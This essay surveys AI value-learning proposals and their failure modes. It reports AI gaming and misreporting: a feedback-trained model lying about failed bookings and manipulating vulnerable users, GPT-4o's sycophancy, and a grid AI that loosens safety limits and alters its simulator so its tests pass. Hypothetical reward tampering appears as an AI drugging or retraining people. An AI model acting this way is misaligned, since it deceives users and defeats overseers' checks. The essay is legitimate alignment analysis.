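A smoker's cravings, her enjoyment of smoking and her stated wish to quit can conflict. Even an AI that measured all three perfectly would need a way to decide which of them count, or how to combine them, before it had an aim. It would face the same problem again when it served more than one person.

### Three systems in one brain

Luke Muehlhauser suggested in *The Human’s Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012) that neuroscience might make conflicts within one person easier to resolve. He drew on a chapter by Peter Dayan, which describes three systems that assign values to options:

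- The goal-directed system predicts where each action would lead and how good the result would be.
- The habitual system stores how well an action has worked before. An animal that has learned to press a lever for cheese will keep pressing after someone poisons the cheese, because the stored value contains no information about what the lever delivers.
- The Pavlovian system draws an animal towards attractive things and away from unpleasant ones. Animals approach food even when an experimenter has arranged for it to recede as they come closer and to return when they back away.

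Muehlhauser thought that on reflection he might reject the habitual and Pavlovian valuations as approximations that take little computation. That would leave the goal-directed system, which might contain something like a utility function that an AI could use.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, distrusted this solution because it would make the task much easier. He imagined someone discovering afterwards that love and friendship had been in the other two systems. Another reader worried that if much of people's fun comes from unplanned actions, they would get a world they had planned but did not enjoy. Muehlhauser defended the model by replying that people would, on reflection, want their minds redesigned so that they enjoyed getting what they wanted.

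On Byrnes's account, the goal-directed system's estimates of how good each result is come ultimately from innate drives, so an AI that discarded everything innate would have no goals left. Pavlovian reactions are also not always out of date. The salt-deprived rats jumped on the lever before they had any chance to learn that salt now tasted good.

### Weights and endorsements

Stuart Armstrong's *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018) keeps all of a person's values and weighs them against one another. He aims for an "adequate" result, meaning one that is not disastrous by the person's present values and that reflects every strong value unless the others weigh strongly against it. He distrusts elegant solutions such as counting only pleasure, because they produce a complete ranking by ignoring most of what people care about.

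His starting point is a set of statements v that a person might accept, such as "I like eating bacon", and a set of reward functions R, each of which scores possible futures. The AI estimates two quantities. The weight w(v) measures how strongly the person holds v, and the endorsement e(v, R) measures how far v approves or disapproves of R. The text describes a resolution function Θ that combines them, which amounts to

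Θ = Σ max(0, Σ w(v) e(v, R)) × R,

where the inner sum runs over the statements and the outer sum over the reward functions.

In Armstrong's example, a man likes bacon and wants to stay slim. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for bacon and 0.5 for slimness, and each statement fully endorses its own reward.

| | Bacon reward | Slimness reward | Θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacon every day | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| No bacon | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
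| Bacon on Sundays | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.82 |

The AI would help him keep bacon for Sundays, a compromise that serves both values fairly well.

The zero in the formula matters when a person merely stops caring about something. Suppose the man also holds, with a weight of 0.7, that he is not worried about his body weight. This statement counts against the slimness reward, so the total for slimness falls to 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The formula replaces this negative total with zero, so the AI ignores slimness rather than trying to make him fat.

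Statements can also endorse or disapprove of other statements, as "short-term values are less important" does, and these judgments can be circular. Suppose "trust your gut" has a weight of 0.6, "think it through" has a weight of 0.5, and each fully disapproves of the other. If the AI considers "trust your gut" first, that statement keeps its weight of 0.6 and "think it through" falls to 0. If it considers "think it through" first, that statement keeps its weight of 0.5 and "trust your gut" falls to 0.1. Armstrong averages over all possible orders, which gives 0.35 for "trust your gut" and 0.25 for "think it through". He presents this as a practical device with no deeper insight behind it.

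Armstrong's 2019 research agenda starts from "partial preferences", which are comparisons people make within a simplified mental picture that leaves out most of the world. Someone choosing between bacon and salad may picture only the next ten minutes. An AI that combined many such comparisons would have to extend each one to facts the person never considered.

### Where the free choice enters

Armstrong then adds liposuction, which in his example costs nothing. The man could eat bacon every day and stay slim, for a total of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. He might object to liposuction, but he has never thought about it, so his current weight for avoiding it is zero.

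Armstrong wants the AI to use the opinion the man would form if he thought about liposuction. But that opinion depends on how it is described to him. If the description begins "lazy people can cheat by...", he will oppose it, and if it begins "efficient people can optimise by...", he will favour it. Suppose his weight for avoiding liposuction would be 0.6 after the first description and 0 after the second, and that avoiding it brings a reward of 1. The AI averages over the futures it considers.

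| Share of futures with the "lazy" description | Average weight for avoiding liposuction | Sunday bacon, no liposuction | Daily bacon with liposuction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.82 | 1.10 |

The AI knows the same things about the man in every row. Whether it recommends liposuction depends on which futures it counts and how it weights them. Armstrong would count only those in which the man forms an opinion and his values develop "naturally", without undue influence from the AI. He says the exact definition is vitally important and still missing. The word "naturally" does not settle this case, since a friend might use either description in ordinary conversation.

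The same choice affects how the AI corrects mistakes. Suppose the man accepts eating pigs and rejects liposuction because he believes humans have souls and pigs do not. If he stops believing in souls, he may stop eating pigs because they can suffer. He may instead accept liposuction because he no longer thinks there is a soul to defile, or he may keep both opinions and start calling them natural. An AI could predict which of these he would do only for a particular course of reflection.

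Averaging can produce a weight that suits neither of the man's possible future selves. If he is equally likely to end up giving a value a weight of 0 or 1, the AI will give it 0.5. If he also wants to agree with the AI's verdict, the AI gains a reason to steer him towards 0.5. Armstrong adds that many people would reject the AI's answer on principle because they dislike being told what they want. He is unsure how to resolve this or how much it matters.

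### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) relies far more heavily on reflection. The basic idea is explained on the forum LessWrong with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows where the diamond is can work out that Fred would ask for box B if he knew too.

Coherent extrapolated volition would do something similar for humanity. An AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to being the people they wish to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would repeat the prediction and adopt the desires that converge as its goal. Tarleton (2010) defends this approach as an alternative to programming one moral theory into the machine, which would force its designers to settle disputes that philosophers have not settled.

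Fred is an easy case because he wants the same thing throughout and lacks one fact. Reflection on values can change a person's desires, and Sotala points out that the result may then depend on the order in which the person considers things. Someone who overrides an intuition in one moral dilemma may weaken it, and then override it in another dilemma where they would otherwise have followed it.

Suppose a man's friend asks him to hire the friend's son over a better-qualified applicant, which sets loyalty against fairness. The friend also asks him to confirm a false alibi to the friend's wife, which sets loyalty against honesty. In each conflict, the stronger intuition prevails and the weaker one loses half its strength.

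| | Strength at the start | Job first, then alibi | Alibi first, then job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Loyalty | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Honesty | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Does he lie to the wife? | – | No | Yes |

In either case, he would give the same answer about the alibi if he reconsidered it. Both versions of him have reflected on the same two questions with the same starting values, and neither has made a mistake that the other could point out.

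Byrnes goes further in *Valence & Normativity* and doubts that reflection must settle down at all. A person who comes to like a new way of thinking about moral questions has changed the rules for every later step, whereas someone reasoning from mathematical axioms is committed to whatever follows from them. The person reflecting might reach any of several conclusions, or keep moving between positions that never quite satisfy them. Byrnes also expects different people to reach different conclusions, because innate drives such as compassion and the wish for admiration vary in strength, and many moral questions require trading one off against another. He suspects that changes in values over the generations resemble a random walk, and that they look like progress only because people judge them by the values they ended up with.

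Defenders of the proposal can answer that the word "coherent" already allows for this, because the AI is meant to act only on desires that converge. In the example, the man gives the job to the better applicant whichever question he considers first, so the AI can act on that preference and leave the decision about the alibi to him. On this reading, order-dependence limits what the procedure can settle but does not make it useless.

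This is a good answer as long as everyone agrees on the procedure. Byrnes's larger worry is that the proposal has many equally plausible detailed versions, which may differ in things like how long people reflect, what they read and whom they talk to. He expects these versions to give importantly different results. An AI could keep only the conclusions common to all of them, but these might amount to little more than a ban on catastrophes. It would still have to choose what to do about everything else, and even leaving things as they are would favour people who prefer the status quo. According to an older LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

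### Values as evolved adaptations

Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025) defines human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer, a definition that does not depend on where reflection leads. These values include a taste for parks and mild temperatures, a desire for all the money in the bank, and the sense of fairness that stops people from taking it. Dearnaley concedes that much of evolutionary psychology is still plausible guesswork. He wants AI systems to complete the science, and claims only that it gives them a clear subject to investigate.

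He expects evolved intuitions to give only a partial order of outcomes, compatible with many utility functions. They clearly count against killing everyone, but they give much less guidance on how to balance individual freedom against social cohesion, and almost none on the moons of Jupiter. Since extinction is irreversible and among the worst outcomes in this order, he would treat survival as a firm constraint and allow trade-offs among other goods.

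A critic replied that human values conflict and include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe, so copying them into an AI would be dangerous. Dearnaley answered that his definition covers only the values that the great majority share. He also does not want an AI to have a survival instinct of its own, only to respect the human one. This answer deals with many individual disagreements, but it does not exclude tribal loyalty, which is widely shared. Dearnaley argues that fairness requires counting every member of society equally and that in a world of global trade this means all of humanity. As the critic observed, concern for everyone is a late and unusual development, and evolution may better support favouring one's own group.

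Some evolved values, such as the love of sugar and fat, now make people ill. Dearnaley expects an AI to ask whether it should respect such tastes, and he admits that evolutionary psychology does not really answer this. His answer resembles coherent extrapolated volition. The AI should discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and were better adapted to their surroundings, but perhaps extrapolate only to a certain point. The proposal leaves fewer questions for people to settle by reflection, but someone still has to decide how far the AI should extrapolate.

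### Preferences that move while the AI acts

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reject the assumption that there is a fixed set of preferences to find. They review research showing that preferences exist in layers, from momentary urges through practical goals and personal commitments to general values. These layers change with age, circumstances and use, and even asking about a preference can alter it. For example, patients view a treatment more favourably when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by the equivalent death rate.

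In their model, the person's preferences θ are part of the system that the AI influences. The next state of the world x, the preferences θ and the person's beliefs b all depend on what the AI does, a, and on how it presents information, m:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ).

The AI tries to improve the person's well-being within five constraints. It must keep conflict between the layers low, bring about a life the person endorses when looking back, limit its influence, avoid making factual errors worse, and preserve the person's options when it is unsure what they want.

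The limit on influence compares the person's preferences under the AI's policy with a baseline, θ⁰, which describes how they would have developed otherwise. If d measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the total must stay within a budget B:

Σ d(θₜ, θ⁰ₜ) ≤ B.

Suppose a child's interest in music, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be 0.6 after a year of lessons from an AI, 0.5 after a year with a human teacher and 0.1 without any lessons. A budget of 0.3 forbids the AI's lessons if the baseline is no teaching, because the difference is 0.5, but allows them if the baseline is a human teacher, because the difference is only 0.1. Kanwal and Tran suggest human tutors as a possible baseline for education, but the equations do not determine which baseline to use.

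Some of the other constraints can easily be met in unwelcome ways. A smoker who wants to quit stops being conflicted if she loses the craving, but also if she gives up the wish to quit. As a contented smoker, she might well approve of giving up that wish, so requiring her to endorse her life in retrospect would not prevent this outcome. The limit on influence then provides most of the protection against it.

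Kanwal and Tran also discuss a stricter rule by Micah Carroll and colleagues, under which an AI may do only what is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Inaction always satisfies this rule, so an AI that followed it would often do nothing. To let the AI do more, its designers have to decide which changes in a person count as improvements. Kanwal and Tran accept this and want the decision stated openly. They have not tested their framework in an experiment or simulation.

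### A person who enjoys cruelty

All these proposals treat a person's values as something an AI should promote, at least in part. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (November 2025), John Wentworth distinguishes a person's values from "goodness". He argues that a person's values show roughly in the "yumminess" or yearning they feel when they imagine something, while goodness is whatever messages a culture spreads about what people should value. Some of these messages help people cooperate, while others mainly make children easier to manage. He advises readers to check which parts of goodness are useful, keep those, and otherwise attend to their own and other people's values.

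A commenter asked about a sadist who gets great pleasure from torturing animals, though his parents and society have taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth's account seems to imply that the sadist values torture, and that he should obey the prohibition only as far as this lets him torture more animals in the long run.

Wentworth replied that the sadist probably wants to keep friends who hate cruelty, which gives him a practical reason to abstain. But he accepted the main implication, that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, they should do so by their own values. He thought people resist this conclusion because they want their own values to be the one true good. When asked about someone who profits by harming others, he said he would wish the person a good life and also try to stop them. Another participant would offer the sadist simulated animals and protect the real ones.

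These replies are consistent, because "should by his own values" does not mean that anyone else should help him. However, an AI's designers still have to make the decision that the distinction was meant to clarify. An AI that served only the sadist would bring him animals. The practical reason for restraint would also weaken, since someone with a capable enough AI might no longer need other people's goodwill. A commenter similarly argued that in economies run by AI, breaking the rules of cooperation could stop having bad consequences for those who break them.

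Byrnes objected that a simple contrast between feelings and social messages leaves out norms that people have made their own. A twelve-year-old girl may be sincerely thrilled by a fashion she absorbed from older teenagers, yet roll her eyes when her parents praise kindness. Wentworth agreed that the fashion is one of her values if it excites her in itself, but not if she is only anxious to be liked. By this test, the sadist's conflict is between two of his own values if the thought of an animal in pain also repels him, but not if he merely fears disapproval.

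Feelings alone are still a poor guide to the values a person would defend. One commenter counts helping sick friends among his values, although the thought of delivering their groceries only annoys him. Another compares a heroin addict with a gay man in a society that condemns both heroin and homosexuality. Each strongly desires something his culture forbids and may be ashamed of it, so Wentworth's account seems to treat them alike. The commenter thinks the addict is right that he does not want to want heroin, but the gay man is wrong that he does not want to want men. Most readers will probably agree, but the commenter offers no way to tell a correct belief of this kind from a mistaken one. An AI would need such a test before it could safely help anyone get rid of a desire.

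### Two people, three options

Even if an AI could resolve the conflicts among each person's values, it would still have to combine the results across people. Suppose two people rate three options as follows.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of the ratings | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Sum after rescaling each person to 0–1 | 1 | 1.35 | 1 |

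Adding the ratings favours option 1. Rescaling them first, so that each person's worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, favours option 2. If the AI multiplies the second person's ratings by c before adding them, option 1 wins when c is below 4/3, option 2 when c is between 4/3 and 6, and option 3 when c is above 6.

Choices cannot determine c because they do not determine the scale of each person's utilities. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and the group all follow expected utility theory, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, the group's ranking must come from a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights.

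Researchers can't compare the strength of two people's feelings from brain measurements alone, just as they can't from choices alone. Suppose the ratings are strengths of a signal recorded in both people's brains, and researchers calibrate the signal by applying the same painful but harmless heat to each person's hand. The signal changes by 2 units in the first person and by 1 in the second. The heat may hurt the first person twice as much, in which case the signals are comparable as they stand, c is 1 and option 1 wins. Or it may hurt both equally but produce a weaker signal in the second person's brain, in which case c is 2 and option 2 wins. The recordings fit both explanations, so the researchers have to add an assumption about how signals relate to feelings in different people.

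They could still make some assumptions more plausible than others. If the second person also reacts less to other painful events and has fewer of the relevant nerve endings, the heat probably hurts them less. People make such rough comparisons whenever they judge that one person's broken leg is worse than another's stubbed toe. A rough comparison is sometimes enough to choose between options. If researchers could establish only that c lies between 2 and 5, option 2 would be the better choice for every value in that range.

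However, some measurements would mislead the AI. Hayden and Niv noted that neurons may adapt their limited firing rates to the options on offer. If so, the brain does some of the rescaling itself, and two people might produce equally strong signals even though one barely cares about the outcome and the other could lose her home. An AI that added up raw dopamine responses would also give people with Parkinson's disease less say, because the disease destroys dopamine neurons. Dearnaley's principle that everyone counts equally does not determine which method to use, because it could mean giving each person the same range of ratings or giving each unit of feeling the same weight.

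Sotala suggests a way to make the weights matter less. People's values may have no single correct endpoint, so AI systems could look for values that as many people as possible could accept, and guide everyone towards them as far as their present values allow. If the second person came to like option 1 as much as option 3, option 1 would win under both methods in the table. But an AI that looked for agreement like this would have a reason to start with the people who were easiest to persuade.

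## When the AI can change the person or the signal

An AI that gains when people agree with it has an incentive to persuade them. Any score computed from people's feelings creates a similar incentive, because the score depends on the person as well as the world, and changing the person may be easier. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, ran into this problem after making one of the first proposals to guide superintelligent machines by human feelings.

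### Machines that want people to be happy

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed laws for robots because a clever enough machine would look for loopholes in them, and proposed giving machines an inborn love of all humans instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition into a far more intelligent machine as its source of reward.

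He warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness. If three people have happiness levels of 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, and it rises to 8.5 if the third person dies. His model for those values was a mother, who values each child and gives most attention to the one who needs it.

In 2003, Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that an imaginary drug, "euphoride", would produce all the required expressions, as would vast numbers of microscopic mannequins. The machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace people. He later asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

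Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its behaviour, and would associate happiness with family, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, added that a superintelligence would recognise faces better than people do, so molecular pictures would not fool it. By then he had also given up the fixed recogniser and proposed that the machine keep relearning what happiness looks like, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognised.

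Better recognition is a good answer to the mannequin example but not to the drug example, because a drugged person's smile is a real human smile. Another member of the list, Robin Lee Powell, argued that the machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied that the machine should look for long-term life satisfaction, which most people would not see in someone in that condition, and asked why it would do something that Powell could see people would not want. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine would act only on what makes them happy.

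Powell answers by distinguishing knowing what people value from being rewarded for it. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard argued that machines much more intelligent than humans should be able to learn what humans value. They probably could, but a machine might know that people would hate a life of electrical bliss and still receive its reward for producing one. Heylighen mentions the common reply that such behaviour would hardly be intelligent, but accepts that reinforcement learning programs exploit loopholes in their reward. Letting the machine relearn the standard also creates a new loophole, because it could influence the people whose agreement defines happiness.

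Hibbard (2014) eventually accepted much of the objection, acknowledging in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that his 2001 proposal might cause an AI to alter people so that they expressed more happiness.

### Three ways to raise the score

The word "wireheading" comes from experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954. They connected wires to the reward centres of rats' brains, and the rats chose to press a lever that delivered current rather than eat. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) distinguishes an AI that deludes itself about its reward from one that corrupts the source of the reward, for example by altering the people who provide it. Everitt and Hutter's constraint deals with the first case, in which an AI tampers with its own sensor. In the second case, such as when an AI drugs its human judge, the sensor can still work correctly.

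Worley's model shows how an AI could corrupt the source of a person's perceptions. Suppose a man's daughter has moved abroad and stopped calling. In world x she starts calling again every Sunday, and in world y a program makes the calls, imitating her voice so well that he never notices. He perceives the two worlds identically, so H(x) = H(y). Worley's preference function depends only on perceived states, so it gives both worlds the same score.

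When a real call and an imitated one score equally, the AI will choose the one it can produce more reliably. Suppose both score 8 and silence scores 1. If the AI asks the daughter to call, she has a 60% chance of agreeing, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2. The imitation always works, so it is worth the full 8.

The AI could also change the valence his perceptions produce without changing the perceptions themselves. With the right drug, a silent Sunday might score 9. Or it could change his lasting values by filling his quiet evenings with praise and good food until he preferred solitude to his daughter's company. On Sotala's and Byrnes's accounts, people come to value things through repeated rewards like these. The new preference could last for years, much longer than the drug's effect.

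Designers could try to block each method, but a remedy for one does not stop the others:

| Remedy | Imitated calls | Drug | Training in solitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the true state of the world | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| Exclude valence caused by direct interference with the brain | Possible | Blocked | Possible |
| Keep using today's valence functions | Possible | Possible | Blocked |

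The first remedy would replace H(x) with x, an option Worley considered for other reasons. Since a brain produces valence only for what it perceives, the score would have to be what the man would feel if he knew the facts. He would hate the imitated calls, but the drug would still work. The second remedy excludes the drug, but not his joy at the imitated voice or his growing pleasure in quiet evenings, since both arise in the ordinary way. Under the third, the AI gains nothing by training him, because today's functions still give a silent Sunday a score of 1. But his brain today would already respond to the drug and the voice.

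Combining the remedies would block all three methods if designers could define each remedy exactly. The second remedy is especially hard to define, because coffee, antidepressants and love songs also change how a brain responds to the world. A rule that excluded all such influences would exclude most of ordinary life from scoring.

### Do people object to the illusion or to the change?

These outcomes are failures only if they conflict with what people value. Philosophers have often cited people's refusal to enter Nozick's experience machine as evidence that they care about reality as well as pleasant experience. If so, any ranking based only on perceived states leaves out something they value.

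But people may refuse because they prefer to keep the life they have. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argued that this status quo bias best explains the usual answer. Felipe De Brigard had tested the idea in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they were already living in a machine and to say whether they would unplug. He concluded that people are reluctant to leave their familiar life, whether it is real or virtual.

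Weijers later designed a scenario to remove such distortions, in which respondents said what a man called Boris should do. According to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, 54.5% of 82 people thought Boris should choose the machine, whereas only 16% of 79 people would enter Nozick's original machine themselves. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it does not isolate status quo bias, because people may also give others advice that they would not follow. A large minority still chose reality for Boris, and with only 82 respondents, the true share of people favouring the machine could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 65%.

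Attachment to the status quo may also express a value. *Experience machine experiments* describes Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep their existing relationships, which could make refusing the machine rational. The father misses his own daughter, so an equally charming imitation would not give him what he wants. An AI that attributed his refusal to bias would make the same kind of normative assumption as one that attributed the choice of cake to bias.

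The surveys therefore suggest that people differ, and do not support giving everyone an illusion. Respondents also knew about the machine, whereas the father would never learn that the calls were fake. If status quo bias is strong, his approval afterwards would be poor evidence too, because people used to an illusion may prefer to stay in it.

### Scoring the future by present values

Hibbard's later repair has people as they are now judge possible futures. The AI builds a model of human society and uses it to simulate where a plan would lead. A simulated copy of each present-day person then explores that future and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The AI combines the scores, giving extra weight to improvements for the people who score the future lowest. Only people who exist at the start count, so the AI cannot gain by creating people who are easy to please. Anyone the plan would kill scores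 that future at 0, so the AI cannot gain by killing discontented people either.

Suppose the father would score three possible futures like this:

| Future | His score afterwards | His score today |
|---|---|---|
| His daughter calls on Sundays | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The AI has taught him to prefer solitude | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| He has befriended the son-in-law he now despises | 0.9 | 0.3 |

An AI that used the father's later scores would have a reason to teach him to prefer solitude, whereas one that used his current scores would try to arrange the calls. Whether it would also reject an imitated voice depends on what it shows his simulated copy of the future. If the copy hears only what the father would hear, it will accept the imitation. To reject it, the copy has to learn what produces the voice. In Hibbard's design, the AI itself supplies the visualisation of the future that the copy sees, and that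 visualisation covers only a short interval.

Present scores also count against the friendship, which many people would call moral growth. Hibbard recognises the problem and argues that people would consider it a catastrophe if AI systems kept serving people's old values. Few people today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore wants the AI to relearn human values periodically.

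Regularly updating the human values an AI serves creates a dilemma, which Hibbard described in 2015. If the AI's future score depends on people's future values, it can raise its score by making people easier to please. If it chooses every action by people's values on one date, and its program later moves that date forward, it may try to remove the update, because serving the new values would score worse by the old ones.

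His solution is to use the values people hold just before each action, but to give the action a score of zero if it makes them easier to please. The test compares two scores for the same stretch of history:

δ(n) = score given by people at a later time n − score given by people just before the action.

The strictest version requires δ(n) to be zero or less at every later time, and a looser one requires this only of the average. In the example, the friendship fails the strict test because its δ is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the training in solitude also fails because its δ is 0.7. An action that made the father dissatisfied with everything would pass. Under the looser version, the AI could make him easier to please in one year and harder to please in another, if the changes cancelled out.

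The AI also has to learn from past zeros which future actions to avoid. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it would do so correctly, and suggests estimating the probability instead.

### Letting present values veto the plan

Sotala proposes using a person's values to judge the AI's actions as well as their outcomes. For instance, before trying to rewrite someone's brain, the AI would check whether doing so is acceptable under that person's values, and it would not be allowed to proceed if it wasn't. He took part of the idea from Paul Christiano's work on AI systems that do what their overseers would approve of.

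The veto can block all three methods because it applies to how the AI gets its result. The father would presumably object to a plan to imitate his daughter, drug him or train him to stop missing her. In the earlier heroin example, the veto is based on the −8 he feels at the thought of taking the drug, not the 50 the drug would produce. But his reaction to a plan may depend on how the AI describes it, as in Armstrong's liposuction example.

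The veto also allows some moral growth. If the father wishes he were less resentful, he can approve of the AI helping him get to know his son-in-law, even if he does not yet look forward to the friendship. Sotala would let an AI suggest situations that a person had not considered, and even steer them towards values that are easier to satisfy, if they approve of this given their present values. Other people might prefer to develop towards an ideal of objective morality, or to resolve their conflicts without help.

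But a person's present approval shows only which changes they welcome now, not whether a change is growth or manipulation. A father who is proud of his resentment could veto the meetings that would change his mind. Yet people are sometimes glad of changes they would once have refused, such as coming to respect a group they grew up despising.

Small changes can also pass the veto one at a time and add up to a large one. Suppose the father would approve any plan that reduced the importance of his daughter's calls by up to 5%, and veto anything larger. If he judges each plan by the values he has at the time, twenty successive 5% reductions would leave the calls with 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of their original importance. He could prevent this by judging every plan by his original values, but then those values would bind him for life. Sotala wants to avoid this "value lock-in", so the veto has to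 be renewable, and designers have to decide how much change to allow between renewals.

### Evidence from systems trained on approval

No existing AI maximises a reading of human valence, but companies do train language models on people's approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this kind of training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated the model's replies. The researchers repeatedly trained the model to make highly rated behaviour more likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely, until the ratings stopped rising.

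The study used 28 sets of scenarios in four groups: therapy-like conversations, bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions. In the booking scenarios, the model's booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so the model learned to claim success. As with the imitated calls, the user approved because of a false belief. In the advice scenarios, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and later gave better ratings, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

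The researchers then made most of the simulated therapy users reward good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. These users' profiles included hints that they were gullible or dependent, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed the hints. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the trained model and the original.

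Adding safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the first model from lying about bookings. But, as with the remedies for Worley's model, blocking one method left another available, and the first model learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather at their destination.

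The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit weaknesses in feedback, but it doesn't measure how often real users' feedback has those weaknesses. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they describe the advice scenarios as unrealistic. They did not run a trial with real people, partly for ethical reasons.

A less controlled case did involve real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery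 in check. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before the release. But OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. Because several things had changed at once, nobody can tell from this account how much the ratings contributed.

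Ratings are a crude measure of approval. Brain measurements would help when users give a high rating to something they did not enjoy, as supporters of signal-based models might expect. But some users probably did enjoy GPT-4o's flattery, and for them an accurate measurement of valence would also have favoured the update.

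## When the model is slightly wrong or its concepts stop applying

An AI that doesn't alter people's brains or opinions could still serve them badly, because its model of their values would contain errors. Worley expected small errors to do more harm as an agent becomes more capable, and several theorems describe conditions under which this happens.

### Leaving out one thing that people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies AI objectives that omit some of what a person values. In its model, the world has L attributes and the person wants more of each, but the AI's objective includes only J of them, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually reduces another. The AI keeps raising its objective towards its maximum.

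Suppose a retired man has £100 a week to spend on comfort and on seeing his friends. His utility is ln(comfort) + ln(friends), with both amounts in pounds, so each extra pound spent on either adds less utility than the one before. He spends £20 on comfort and £80 on friends, and he tells an AI to increase his comfort.

| Comfort (the AI's objective) | Friends | His utility |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | £80 | 7.4 |
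| £50 | £50 | 7.8 |
| £80 | £20 | 7.4 |
| £99 | £1 | 4.6 |
| £99.99 | £0.01 | 0.0 |

The AI helps at first. Once it passes £50 it does harm, and after £80 he is worse off than when he started, but the AI continues because its objective is still rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result. The AI will eventually push the person's utility down to any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any choice of attributes and any method of optimisation. An objective that captured 99 of 100 valued attributes would fail as surely as one that captured two, though perhaps much later, since the theorem gives no timescale.

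The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that every omitted good uses resources that the AI could spend on its objective. If visits from friends kept the man healthy, and therefore comfortable, the AI would have a reason to preserve some of them. The second is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse. If his utility were simply comfort plus friends, every way of spending the £100 would be worth 100, and neglecting his friends would not make him worse off. The third is that the omitted good can fall low enough to matter. If his family insisted on at least £20 a week for friends, he would end up no worse off than he began. Diminishing returns are common enough to make the second assumption plausible for most things people value, but the other two can fail.

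The theorem is a particular problem for models that list what people need, such as set-point models, because a forgotten set point is an omitted attribute.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a fixed objective that scores outcomes must contain to be safe. In their example, an AI maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its objective rewards fewer power cuts and more passed simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could fix this once they noticed it, but they could not list every such failure in advance.

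The central theorem gives a minimum number of bits:

bits ≥ D / p.

Here p is a capable AI's best chance of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The division by p reflects the need for fallback plans, because the AI will often be unable to reach a given safe outcome.

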